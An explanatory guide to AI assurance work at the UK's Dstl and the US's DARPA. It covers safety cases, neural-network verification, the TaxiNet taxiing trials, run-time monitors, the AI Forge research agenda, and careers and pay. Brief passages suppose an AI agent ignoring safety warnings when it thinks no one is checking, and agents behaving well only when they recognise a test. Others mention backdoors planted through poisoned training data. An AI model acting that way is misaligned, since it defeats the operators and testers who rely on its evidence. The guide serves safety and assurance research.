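# Working on AI assurance at defence research agencies such as Dstl and DARPA

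## What are Dstl and DARPA, and what do they mean by AI assurance?

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the in-house science organisation of the UK Ministry of Defence. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. Both fund work on AI assurance, which means gathering and weighing evidence that an AI system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. The systems range from drones that steer themselves to language models that help staff plan an operation.

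The most important difference for job seekers is that Dstl employs scientists to do research, while DARPA has no laboratories. Dstl also commissions research from companies and universities. DARPA's technical staff stay for only a few years, and they design research programmes and pay other people to carry them out. A researcher who wants to test AI systems can do so as a Dstl employee, but would normally do it for DARPA while working at a university or company that holds a DARPA award.

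### Dstl

Dstl dates from 2001, when the government part-privatised the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. The larger part became the company QinetiQ, and the Ministry of Defence kept the rest for work it wanted inside government, such as chemical and biological defence. Dstl's anniversary article *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons* puts the present staff at around 4,800, most of them scientists, engineers and analysts, at Porton Down in Wiltshire and Portsdown Hill in Hampshire. Dstl has more than 20 specialisms, including AI, lasers, quantum technology and explosives forensics, so the total headcount is a poor guide to how many people work on AI.

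Dstl is an executive agency, which means it belongs to the Ministry of Defence but has its own chief executive and accounts. Most of its staff are civil servants. It recovers its running costs by charging its customers, according to the ministry's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl)* (2025), the document that sets its terms. Its main customer is the ministry itself. Dstl scientists usually work on questions that someone in government has agreed to pay for.

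Dstl also buys a lot from outside suppliers. For example, it contracted L3Harris to develop an uncrewed vessel as a test platform for its work on autonomous boats, according to Dstl's *Robotics and autonomous systems*. The same page says the laboratory's own areas of expertise include designing and testing systems to check that they behave as intended and are not open to attack.

Dstl is now part of the National Armaments Director Group, which the Ministry of Defence set up in March 2025 to bring science, procurement, infrastructure and support under one head. The group manages a single investment budget in place of eight separate procurement budgets, and part of its job is to speed up procurement, according to the ministry's *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires*. People who test AI are therefore in the same group as people under orders to buy equipment faster. This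 may help test results reach purchasing decisions, but it may also put testers under more pressure to finish.

### DARPA

The Eisenhower administration created DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its task was to prevent another technological surprise to the United States. In the early 2020s it had about 220 government employees, close to 100 of them program managers, who ran some 250 programmes on a budget of roughly $4 billion a year. Dstl has more than twenty times as many staff, but this overstates the difference in size because other organisations employ the people who do DARPA's research.

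A DARPA programme starts with a program manager, who designs it and later chooses and oversees the teams it funds. Suppose a program manager thinks that better methods could show, before a delivery drone flies, how often its camera will miss a power line. The manager first has to persuade DARPA's leadership, by tradition by answering a list of questions from George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the mid-1970s. What are you trying to do? How do people do it today? What is new in your approach? Who cares? What will it cost? How will you check progress midway and at the end?

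If the leadership approves, DARPA publishes a solicitation, often called a "broad agency announcement". It describes the problem, the phases and the results that teams must reach, but mostly leaves the method to them. Universities, companies and laboratories send proposals, often a short abstract first and then the full version, and government reviewers assess them. The winners sign contracts or other agreements and become "performers", DARPA's word for teams that do research under its awards. Several performers may try different approaches to the power-line problem while a separate team measures how each is doing.

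A phase commonly lasts a year or two. When it ends, the program manager compares results with targets and can continue a performer's funding, redirect the work or stop it. The handover, which DARPA calls transition, comes after three to five years in total. A military service or a company takes up the result, or the performers publish it for anyone to use. DARPA does not keep equipment in service, so a sound method for checking drones can end as a report if no one adopts it.

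### What counts as assurance

Dstl's fullest public account of AI assurance is *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a "biscuit book", or guide short enough to read over tea. It defines assurance as providing "a compelling case for the trustworthiness of the system or the algorithm", which is not a guarantee. The guide also calls for evidence both for and against trustworthiness. It says testers should try to make the system misbehave, and that they probably haven't looked hard enough if they find nothing against it.

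The delivery drone's camera feeds a neural network, a program that has learned from labelled pictures to tell trees, masts and wires from open sky. The network is a learning-enabled component, meaning its behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Ordinary software around it converts "obstacle ahead" into a command to slow down or turn.

With ordinary software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that meets it, test that code, and use the results to argue for how the whole machine will behave. An engineer can't do this with the network, because nobody writes down what a wire looks like. The training pictures stand in for that part of the specification, but only loosely. If they include no wires against grey cloud, the drone has in effect had no instruction about them. The guide states openly that the network's ability to respond to scenes no one foresaw is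 both why people want it and why it is hard to vouch for.

Some of the evidence concerns how the developers worked, such as whether several people labelled the same pictures and anyone looked into the disagreements, whether the team kept its test pictures apart from its training pictures, and whether it controlled who could alter the data. The last of these matters because a small number of malicious changes can plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker triggers later. Other evidence comes from testing the finished software, and the guide recommends that testers consider which kinds of input they have covered. The software will accept any picture, including pure noise. Only some of these pictures can be expected in flight, including pictures from a cracked lens and scenes that an enemy has arranged to fool the drone. A high score on clear daylight photographs is little evidence that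 the software can handle either of those.

The drone's safety also depends on the hardware and software around the network. Tests should run on the flight hardware, because the onboard computer may store numbers less precisely than the machines that trained the network, and may respond too slowly to avoid a collision. Designers can also add a run-time monitor, software that watches a system in operation and raises an alarm or hands over to a simpler backup. On the drone, this might be a range sensor and a few lines of code that stop it in the air whenever something comes within five metres. With a monitor, designers need less confidence in the network, but they still need some, because a drone that keeps stopping delivers no supplies. Stopping can also be unsafe. The guide's example is a vehicle stationary on a level crossing, and a drone hovering over a road on its last minutes of battery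 is in a similar position.

All this goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the drone, the top claim might be that it can fly between two named bases in daylight and light wind without endangering people below. If the army then wants to fly it at night, somebody has to re-examine the argument.

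How much evidence is enough depends on the likelihood and consequences of failure, and on exposure, which means how many systems there are and how long they run. Suppose each drone meets 50 obstacles a day and fails to detect one in 100,000. A single drone would then miss an obstacle about every five and a half years, but a fleet of a thousand would miss one every two days. According to the guide, nobody has settled what level of assurance is proportionate to a given risk. Engineers working on AI also have no agreed good practice, as they do for older technology, so they must argue case by case. The guide came out in 2021, before large language models were in wide use, and these models have not made the problem easier.

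### What assurance is not

Test and evaluation, the military's term for measuring how a system performs before and after it enters service, supplies much of the evidence. It cannot supply all of it, because showing that failures are very rare takes a very large number of trials. If the drone misses a fraction *p* of obstacles, the chance of *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below one in 100,000, the testers therefore need about 300,000 encounters without a miss. Even then, the result holds only if the encounters are independent and resemble those the drone will meet in service. Simulation can provide that many encounters, but relying on it requires evidence that the simulator is realistic.

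Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. For the drone, an engineer might prove that no change of up to 1 per cent in the brightness of each pixel can turn one particular picture of a mast from "obstacle" into "clear". Within that range the proof beats any number of tests. Outside it the proof has no force, and nobody can write a formula for "every picture that contains a wire". It is often easier to prove something about the simple parts, for instance that the monitor's code always orders a stop when the sensor reads less than five metres. (Engineers also use plain "verification" for any check against a specification, with or without a proof, and this causes a fair amount of confusion.)

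Alignment researchers try to make a model's aims match what its makers intend. The obstacle network hardly has aims, but it can be wrong about a wire, and assurance has to deal with that. A more capable AI agent in charge of the delivery round, trained to arrive on time, might learn to ignore the network's warnings because they slow it down. An alignment researcher would try to train an agent that does not do this, while an assurance researcher would ask what evidence could show that the agent does not do it, including when it has no reason to think anyone is checking. The two jobs overlap most for the agents that are hardest to test. Assurance also covers problems that alignment leaves aside, such as cracked lenses and slow processors, and it always starts from a use that somebody else has chosen.

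### Who uses the evidence, and under what rules

Britain's main rulebook is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). Its first part, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), binds the ministry's staff, including those who provide research at any stage of maturity, so it applies to Dstl's scientists. Risk owners, the people who answer for a particular risk, must judge whether the evidence is adequate, and must keep doing so for as long as the system exists.

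A team building the delivery drone would have to define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work. It would need separate data for training, for its own tests and for verification by another team. It would have to show that the AI works up to the limits of those conditions and behaves safely beyond them. If the drone replaces a human pilot, the team may argue that the risk is no greater than with the pilot. If gaps in the evidence leave too much risk, staff are not allowed to adopt AI at all.

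The more ethical risk remains after safeguards, the more senior the approval a project needs. The part of the ministry that runs the project can approve minor and moderate cases. Major cases go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. AI that helps deliver physical force gets special attention whatever its rating. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each main organisation in the ministry has also appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance.

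Practice is some way behind JSP 936, which the ministry's cover note calls "the aiming point or ideal end state". The note also says that many of the supporting tools are still in development. The second part, which contains the detailed guidance, is not public. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) is entirely about the practical difficulties of implementing the first part. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, which made one due by November 2026, but the November 2024 version appears to be the latest public one. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* still treated JSP 936 as the main framework in 2026.

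Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, want the new British government to invest in mandatory testing and in openness about how the armed forces use AI. Much testing is already mandatory on paper. Their point about openness is harder to answer, because outsiders cannot tell whether a given safety case exists or is any good.

The American counterpart to JSP 936, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers only weapons, whereas JSP 936 covers even personnel software. The directive wouldn't apply to an unarmed supply drone unless the drone were armed and allowed to select targets. Commanders and operators would then have to be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Most such weapons also need a review by senior officials, who read the test evidence, before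 development and another before fielding. A DARPA performer's results go first to the program manager who decides on the next phase, and reach a weapons review only if a military service takes up the work.

The department first issued the directive in 2012. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to read. Much of the dispute is about definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions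 Don’t Need an Overhaul* complains that people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons, and asks for tighter wording. The definitions matter to anyone who produces assurance evidence because a weapon's category decides whether it needs the senior review.

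## How do they try to show that a learning system is safe?

One way to show that a self-driving vehicle is safe is to drive it until its accident record matches a human driver's. DARPA (2017) rejected this approach when it announced Assured Autonomy, its main programme on the safety of vehicles that learn. Physical trials alone could run into the millions and take decades, and simulation gives little confidence about rare disasters. In *Assured Autonomy*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, the programme manager Neema (2017) cited a RAND estimate that the driving would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. The programme set out to replace most of that driving with other kinds of evidence.

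### Continual assurance

Older safety standards assume that a system stops changing once it enters service. On its web page, DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme proposes "continual assurance" instead. Engineers give a provisional assurance at design time, then monitor and update it for as long as the system operates.

One example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. Engineers first build a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves, what the network receives and what conditions it will meet. They then use the model to prove what they can about the design, and run simulations to look for failures in the rest. Neema called the results "conditional evidence" because they hold only under certain assumptions, such as that the camera's pictures resemble the training pictures.

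Researchers then attach run-time monitors that check those assumptions during operation. Their readings go into a safety case that software can re-evaluate as the aircraft moves. If the lens fogs over, the evidence that depended on clear pictures no longer counts, and the aircraft has to slow down or stop.

DARPA encouraged teams to work on design, monitoring and the safety case together, but a contractor that supplied a test vehicle could not also win an award for any of those three tasks. Neema's plan had three phases over four years. By the last phase, monitors were to use no more than 10 per cent of a system's normal computing resources, and the number of physical trials was to fall to a thousandth of the usual 10,000 to 100,000. These targets were examples, and bidders had to propose their own.

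### A proof small enough to do by hand

A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which typically multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose one unit's output is *y* = max(0, 2*a* − *b*), where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is lowest when *a* is smallest and *b* is largest, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the safety limit is 1.2, this proves that the unit stays below it for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

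Bounding the output gets harder when units are combined. If the network also has a second unit, *z* = max(0, *a* + *b*), which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and outputs *y* − *z*, the two ranges alone allow an output as high as 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. But *y* reaches 1.1 only when *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1, and *z* is then 0.7, so the true maximum is 0.4. Using only the ranges therefore cannot prove a limit of 0.5, even though the limit holds.

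One remedy is to cut the ranges of *a* and *b* in half and check the four combinations separately. The highest bound is then exactly 0.5, which is enough. Better tools also account for *y* and *z* depending on the same inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

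The first proof doesn't show that real inputs will stay in the assumed range or that 1.2 was the right limit. If *a* reaches 0.7 while *b* is 0.1, the output is 1.3, and the proof is still correct but doesn't apply. A run-time monitor can check for inputs outside the range. Whether 1.2 was the right limit depends on what the vehicle does at 1.2, which can't be calculated from the network alone.

### TaxiNet

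Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy as an experimental system for steering an aircraft on the ground. Its neural network uses pictures from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its angle to that line. Hand-written software turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

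In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) looked for conditions in which the system failed. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers on the team which pictures it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data. They ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, with random weather and a random time between 6 am and 6 pm. The aircraft started up to 8 metres off the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. To pass, it had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there.

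TaxiNet passed in 55 per cent of runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. The researchers then looked for patterns in the failures. TaxiNet did badly in the dim early morning, and it veered off about 1,450 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. They suspected the aircraft's own shadow, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. When they gave the steering software the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates, all the failed runs passed, so the network had caused every failure.

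The team retrained the network on the same number of pictures, chosen to cover more conditions.

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on more evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra pictures of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

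The last version did best overall, but it was worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues said that a 14 per cent failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy. The percentages are also a poor guide to ordinary taxiing, because many of the starting positions were deliberately awkward. What the search found about the shadow is probably worth more than the percentages, because few engineers would have thought to write a requirement about it.

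### Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway

Simulation can find failures but cannot rule them out. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) tried to rule out failures in a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. NASA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the work, not DARPA. They faced the same problem as with the drone's wires, because nobody can define the set of all pictures that look like a runway.

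They trained a second network to draw the pictures. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They connected it to the steering network, so the combined network had four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the full range of steering angles the network could command and used that to find every cell the aircraft could reach next.

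The result was a guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever it starts across the width, provided it is pointing roughly the right way. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it also reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

The proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulated pictures from a 200-metre stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day to future work, so the proof does not cover the dim mornings and moving shadows that had confused TaxiNet. The pictures were also tiny. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the earlier work had reduced them from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey.

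Researchers also disagreed on how far an aircraft could stray from the runway centreline. Boeing's limit was 1.5 metres, while *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) used 2 metres in its study of taxiing. Katz and colleagues counted a failure only at the runway's edge, 10 metres from the centreline. The same system could pass one of these tests and fail another simply because the limits differed.

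### Monitors for a network that nobody trusts

Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, assumed that the network would sometimes be wrong and built safeguards around it. Cofer (2020) describes the design in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. One monitor estimates the aircraft's position from GPS, another finds the centreline with conventional image processing, and a third uses inertial sensors. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a controller slows or stops the aircraft if the aircraft is too far from the centreline or soon will be.

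For the demonstration, the team deliberately trained a network poorly by using only morning pictures, then ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gave no figures for how often they succeeded or how often they stopped the aircraft unnecessarily, so the demonstration is evidence that the design can work, but not that it is reliable.

Cofer also asked whether engineers can always build a monitor that is easier to verify than the network it watches. They can on a runway, because GPS and a painted line provide the same information more simply. A simple alternative is much less obvious for a network that has to tell a civilian from a soldier.

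Teams in the programme also tested their methods on real vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that a small test aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and went round it, and that it stopped when something obscured its camera. Other teams worked with an army ground vehicle and with an undersea vehicle that inspected equipment on the seabed. Neema said important work remained before any of this was fit for real use.

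### What the programme left behind

The most tangible results are tools, including VerifAI, the Berkeley software used in the TaxiNet tests, and programs from Vanderbilt University for designing and checking systems with learning-enabled components. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* also lists safety workshops, a community of researchers and practitioners, and a competition in neural-network verification. DARPA was one of several funders of the competition's early years, according to the acknowledgements in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023).

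VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, has taken place every year since 2020. Teams submit software that must either prove a stated property of a network or find an input that violates it, within a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, because a false proof of safety is worse than no proof. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was built largely by an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, over two months.

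The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Another network, developed from the taxiing work, had 203,000. The organisers tested the tools on networks of these sizes, but a tool may run out of time on a large network without proving anything. A few million parameters is a safer figure for a completed proof. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed one for an image classifier from a set whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues.

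Size is only part of the difficulty. The competition also includes vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. To make verification feasible, contributors cut these models to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the resulting models classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. The task is to prove that a model's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by at most one brightness step out of 255, which is far less than proving that a vehicle is safe.

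Memory is also a practical limit. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its parameters alone, before verification begins. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the parameters over two processors and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on some wide networks, with identical results. This is useful, but large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Even a bigger computer could not prove that a model "gives the commander sound advice", because nobody has a formula for that property.

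### Dstl's templates for safety cases

Somebody still has to combine the proofs, test results and monitor readings into an argument that the system is safe. Dstl paid Adelard, a British safety consultancy, to work on this, and in 2021 Robin Bloomfield and colleagues there published *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. Each template outlines an argument that a team can adapt to its own system. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, learning-enabled components, systems with a safety monitor, and changes to a system over time.

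They also include "defeaters", which are reasons an argument may fail. Suppose the claim is that the taxiing aircraft will stay on the runway because a monitor halts it whenever the network goes wrong. One defeater is that the monitor and the network use the same camera, so a smear of oil could mislead both. Another is that an enemy may jam GPS. A third is that halting may be dangerous when another aircraft is about to land. For each defeater, the team must find evidence against it, change the design, or record the doubt for the person who accepts the risk.

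Templates save time and make it harder to forget a whole category of hazard, but a busy team can end up filling them in without much thought. Defeaters partly prevent this, provided that whoever writes them is free to raise objections that would embarrass the project. Neither can supply missing evidence, and TaxiNet would still have had a 14 per cent failure rate however well its safety case was organised.

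More recent British work has moved towards security and everyday practice. Dstl is a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024 to study attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Cockburn and Farrow's 2026 paper on the Ministry of Defence's AI rules is an example of the work on everyday practice. Dstl publishes less of its assurance research than DARPA does, so outsiders find it harder to judge what it has achieved since the templates.

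### From vehicles to general-purpose AI

TaxiNet performed one task, and its designers could measure failure in metres. A general-purpose model may do many different tasks, such as summarising intelligence and writing software, and a model of its surroundings would have to include almost anything people can type. DARPA took up the problem in summer 2023 with two workshops called AI Forward, which brought together about 200 participants. They discussed the theory of what AI systems can and cannot do, how to engineer systems that work outside the laboratory, and how people and AI can work together.

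DARPA has since funded several programmes on the same questions as those workshops, though it is hard to trace any one programme to them. Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) combines theory and experiment to work out when an AI system's performance can be guaranteed. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract for the company to build an evaluation toolkit and carry out AIQ's test and evaluation. Another programme, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning, whose steps are easier to check, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

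The largest change of direction is AI Forge, a programme that DARPA and the NSF announced in June 2026 to fund university research on reliable and secure AI. It began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead work on interpretability, control and robustness. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met to agree on the problems. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the first research agenda, lists 15 challenges, five in each of these three areas.

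Interpretability means making an AI system's behaviour understandable to people. Researchers are expected to find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and to trace failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, including in models whose insides they cannot examine. They are also expected to automate explanations without producing fluent but false ones. AI control covers ways to keep AI systems within the bounds their operators set. Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps working while someone attacks it, for example by planting malicious training data, probing it thousands of times a second with another AI, or taking over one member of a team of AI agents.

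DARPA planned to revise the agenda every six months. The second version has nine challenges and adds AI assurance as a fourth area, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. One of the two assurance challenges is to check scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, a problem the first agenda had placed under interpretability. The other is to keep the case for trusting a system defensible as conditions change. This resembles the continual assurance of 2017, but the systems are now far harder to model than an aircraft on a runway.

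### How much of this is civilian safety research?

A civilian researcher who studies how models reach their answers, or how people can check work they could not do themselves, would recognise most of the defence agencies' research agenda. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, recommends the programme as a way of getting alignment research into government and military use. Methods developed for military systems should also be useful in civilian ones, since a technique that finds a backdoor in a military model would probably find one in a hospital's.

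The official case for a separate programme, as NSF argues, is that industry neglects these problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. This is only partly convincing, because AI companies have good commercial reasons to want models that they understand and that resist attack, and they already research both. The argument is stronger for connecting AI to old military equipment, or for producing evidence that a military certification official will accept.

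Defence researchers mostly measure a system's success by how well it carries out its operator's intent. Civilian alignment researchers care about that too, but many also want to know whether the intent is good and how the system affects everyone else.

The agendas differ most clearly on systems that keep learning in the field. Assured Autonomy treated continued learning as a reason why old safety cases fail. AI Forge's first agenda holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and calls for research on securing such learning against an enemy who feeds it bad data. A civilian safety researcher might first ask whether a system that lives depend on should be learning in the field at all.

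## How does a safety researcher get to work there, and on what terms?

A safety researcher can take a staff post at Dstl, serve a term as a DARPA program manager, or join a university or company funded by either agency. Dstl takes only British citizens, and DARPA appoints only US citizens as program managers. Funded research is more open. For example, a foreign postdoc can work on an AI Forge project if the programme approves.

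### A staff post at Dstl

Dstl advertises its vacancies on the Civil Service Jobs website. It requires all recruits to pass security vetting and to have lived in the UK for the past five years. Posts that need Developed Vetting, the clearance for regular access to the most sensitive material, require ten years of residence. In a recent advert for AI specialists, Dstl also ruled out anyone with a second nationality. It suggests that such people try its partner organisations.

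The same advert covers three grades. A Level 4 data scientist carries out non-routine work and deals with customers. A Level 5 senior data scientist also oversees the technical and safety aspects of projects. A Level 6 principal directs and reviews colleagues' work and may brief senior officials. Applicants need either a 2:1 (upper second-class) degree or better in a numerical subject, or comparable skills. A master's or doctorate helps but is not essential.

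Most of that work is general data science. Dstl's *Data Scientist* (2023) advertised a post better suited to a safety researcher, in "autonomy dependability" within the Cyber Security and Safety Group. The successful applicant would check whether AI in military systems did what it should, look for ways to attack it, and write up the findings for non-specialist officials. The group had also run trials on Salisbury Plain with the United States and Australia, in which teams retrained the AI models of air and ground vehicles during the mission. Such retraining can invalidate an existing safety case, so the trials gave assurance staff a hard problem to study.

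Staff also spend time managing other people's research. Dstl's *Systems Engineers and Scientists*, an advert for robotics posts, lists testing in war games, simulations and live exercises alongside setting requirements for industry and checking that companies meet them. Anyone who wants to run experiments all day may want to ask how the team divides its time.

Dstl employees have limited choice over which problems they work on, because a government customer usually has to pay for the work. They probably have more say over the method. Dstl tells applicants to the graduate programme it launched in autumn 2026 that it can't describe the work in much detail until they have started and have their clearance.

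The 2023 advert offered opportunities to present at conferences, and Dstl has released some assurance work, including its biscuit book. But civil servants need permission to publish anything that draws on official information. A result that depends on classified data may never be published, even if the method is harmless. An applicant who cares about publishing could ask at interview to see the team's last few public papers.

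### How the pay compares

Dstl's pay is low for AI specialists. The clearest figures come from two older, undated Dstl adverts, *AI & Data Science Specialists* and *Principal Technical Lead*, and a newer one for a job outside AI, *Toxicologist Pharmacologist*. The nearest comparison is the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which advertised a post in its defence AI security team (*Data Scientist, Defence and National Security*, 2026) and later a senior defence post.

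The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a civilian government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, recruited a team leader through *Head Cyber and Autonomous Systems*. Two other public employers also wanted people with assurance skills. The Ministry of Defence sought them in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*, and the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, sought a principal scientist for trustworthy AI.

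| Post | Year | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Dstl, AI and data science specialist | undated | £27,620 |
| Dstl, principal technical lead in data science | undated | £44,667 |
| Dstl, toxicologist or pharmacologist | 2026 | £50,066 |
| Alan Turing Institute, defence data scientist | 2026 | £45,505 to £51,241 |
| Alan Turing Institute, senior defence data scientist | 2026 | from £54,612 |
| Ministry of Defence, AI assurance lead | 2026 | £61,630 |
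| National Physical Laboratory, principal scientist | 2026 | from £69,654 |
| AISI, head of cyber and autonomous systems | 2026 | £105,000 |

The Dstl figures are probably the bottom of each pay range, and the two undated salaries have probably risen since. A job-board copy of another undated Dstl advert lists £32,630 to £65,120 for AI specialists, but this is weak evidence of current pay. The posts differ in seniority, with the AISI post the most senior.

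The AISI salary is £58,040 in base pay plus a £46,960 technical talent allowance. The base pay is only about £8,000 more than Dstl's newest figure, so most of the gap comes from the allowance. A government body can evidently pay AI specialists much more than the usual civil service rate when it has permission.

Dstl's pension makes up some of the pay gap with private employers. On top of the £50,066 salary, Dstl contributed £14,504, or 29 per cent of salary, towards a pension based on salary and length of service rather than investment returns. This does little to close the gap with AISI, which also offers civil service pensions. Dstl staff get 25 days' leave, rising to 30 after five years, and can ask for part-time or compressed hours. Some can work partly from home, but those who work on a classified network should expect to be on site.

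### A term as a DARPA program manager

According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, the agency appoints program managers for two years and can extend the appointment to four. They work in Arlington, Virginia, and must be able to get and keep a security clearance. Applicants send a CV and answer Heilmeier's questions in an unclassified proposal for a new programme.

A safety researcher might propose a programme to detect AI agents that behave well only when they recognise a test. The proposal would need to explain how people look for such behaviour today, who in the armed forces would use a better method, and what result after 18 months would justify more money. The last may be hardest for an alignment researcher, since many alignment problems have no agreed measure of progress.

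DARPA has no fixed profile for program managers, but it looks for people who have already produced important ideas. DARPA's *Program Managers* describes them as having deep experience in industry, universities, defence or government, so someone who has just finished a doctorate is unlikely to get the post and would do better to work for a performer first.

A DARPA program manager does no laboratory work. A typical week might include reading proposals, questioning a team about a missed milestone, and persuading an army office to try a method once it is ready. But the manager has unusual influence over what other people study. DARPA's budget in the early 2020s works out at about $40 million a year per program manager, although some of that pays for running the agency.

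CRA's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), an article from a North American association of computing researchers, explains that short terms make managers feel they have to hurry, prevent them from building empires, and keep DARPA always hiring. The drawback is that a manager may leave before a programme ends. If a manager spends the first year getting a four-year programme approved, somebody else will run the end of it, even if DARPA grants the full extension to the manager's term.

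DARPA promises "competitive compensation" but gives no figure on its recruitment page. A rough guide is DARPA's *Management and Program Analyst Job in Arlington, VA* (2025), which offered $167,603 to $195,200 for a senior personnel post at the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. Part of that job was managing DARPA's special hiring schemes, including one for attracting experts in science and engineering and another that lets universities lend staff to the government. A program manager's pay could depend a good deal on the hiring scheme and on previous salary.

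Federal criminal law forbids officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, or those of a spouse, a current outside employer or an organisation with which they are negotiating a job. A manager on loan from a university could not normally judge that university's bid. One with shares in an AI company might have to sell them or stay out of decisions about awards to that company. Former managers can never represent anyone else to the government over a specific contract they handled. These rules matter in AI safety because there are few experts, and many of them have worked for, or hope to join, the organisations that would bid.

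Program managers write more solicitations and milestones than papers, so several years in the job will probably leave a gap in a researcher's publication record. Anyone who plans to return to a university should discuss this with the department before taking the job.

### Funded research: the case of AI Forge

A performer sets its own researchers' pay but must follow DARPA's rules as a condition of the award. AI Forge is a useful example because its rules are public. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition. GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, explains how it works in *About AI Forge*.

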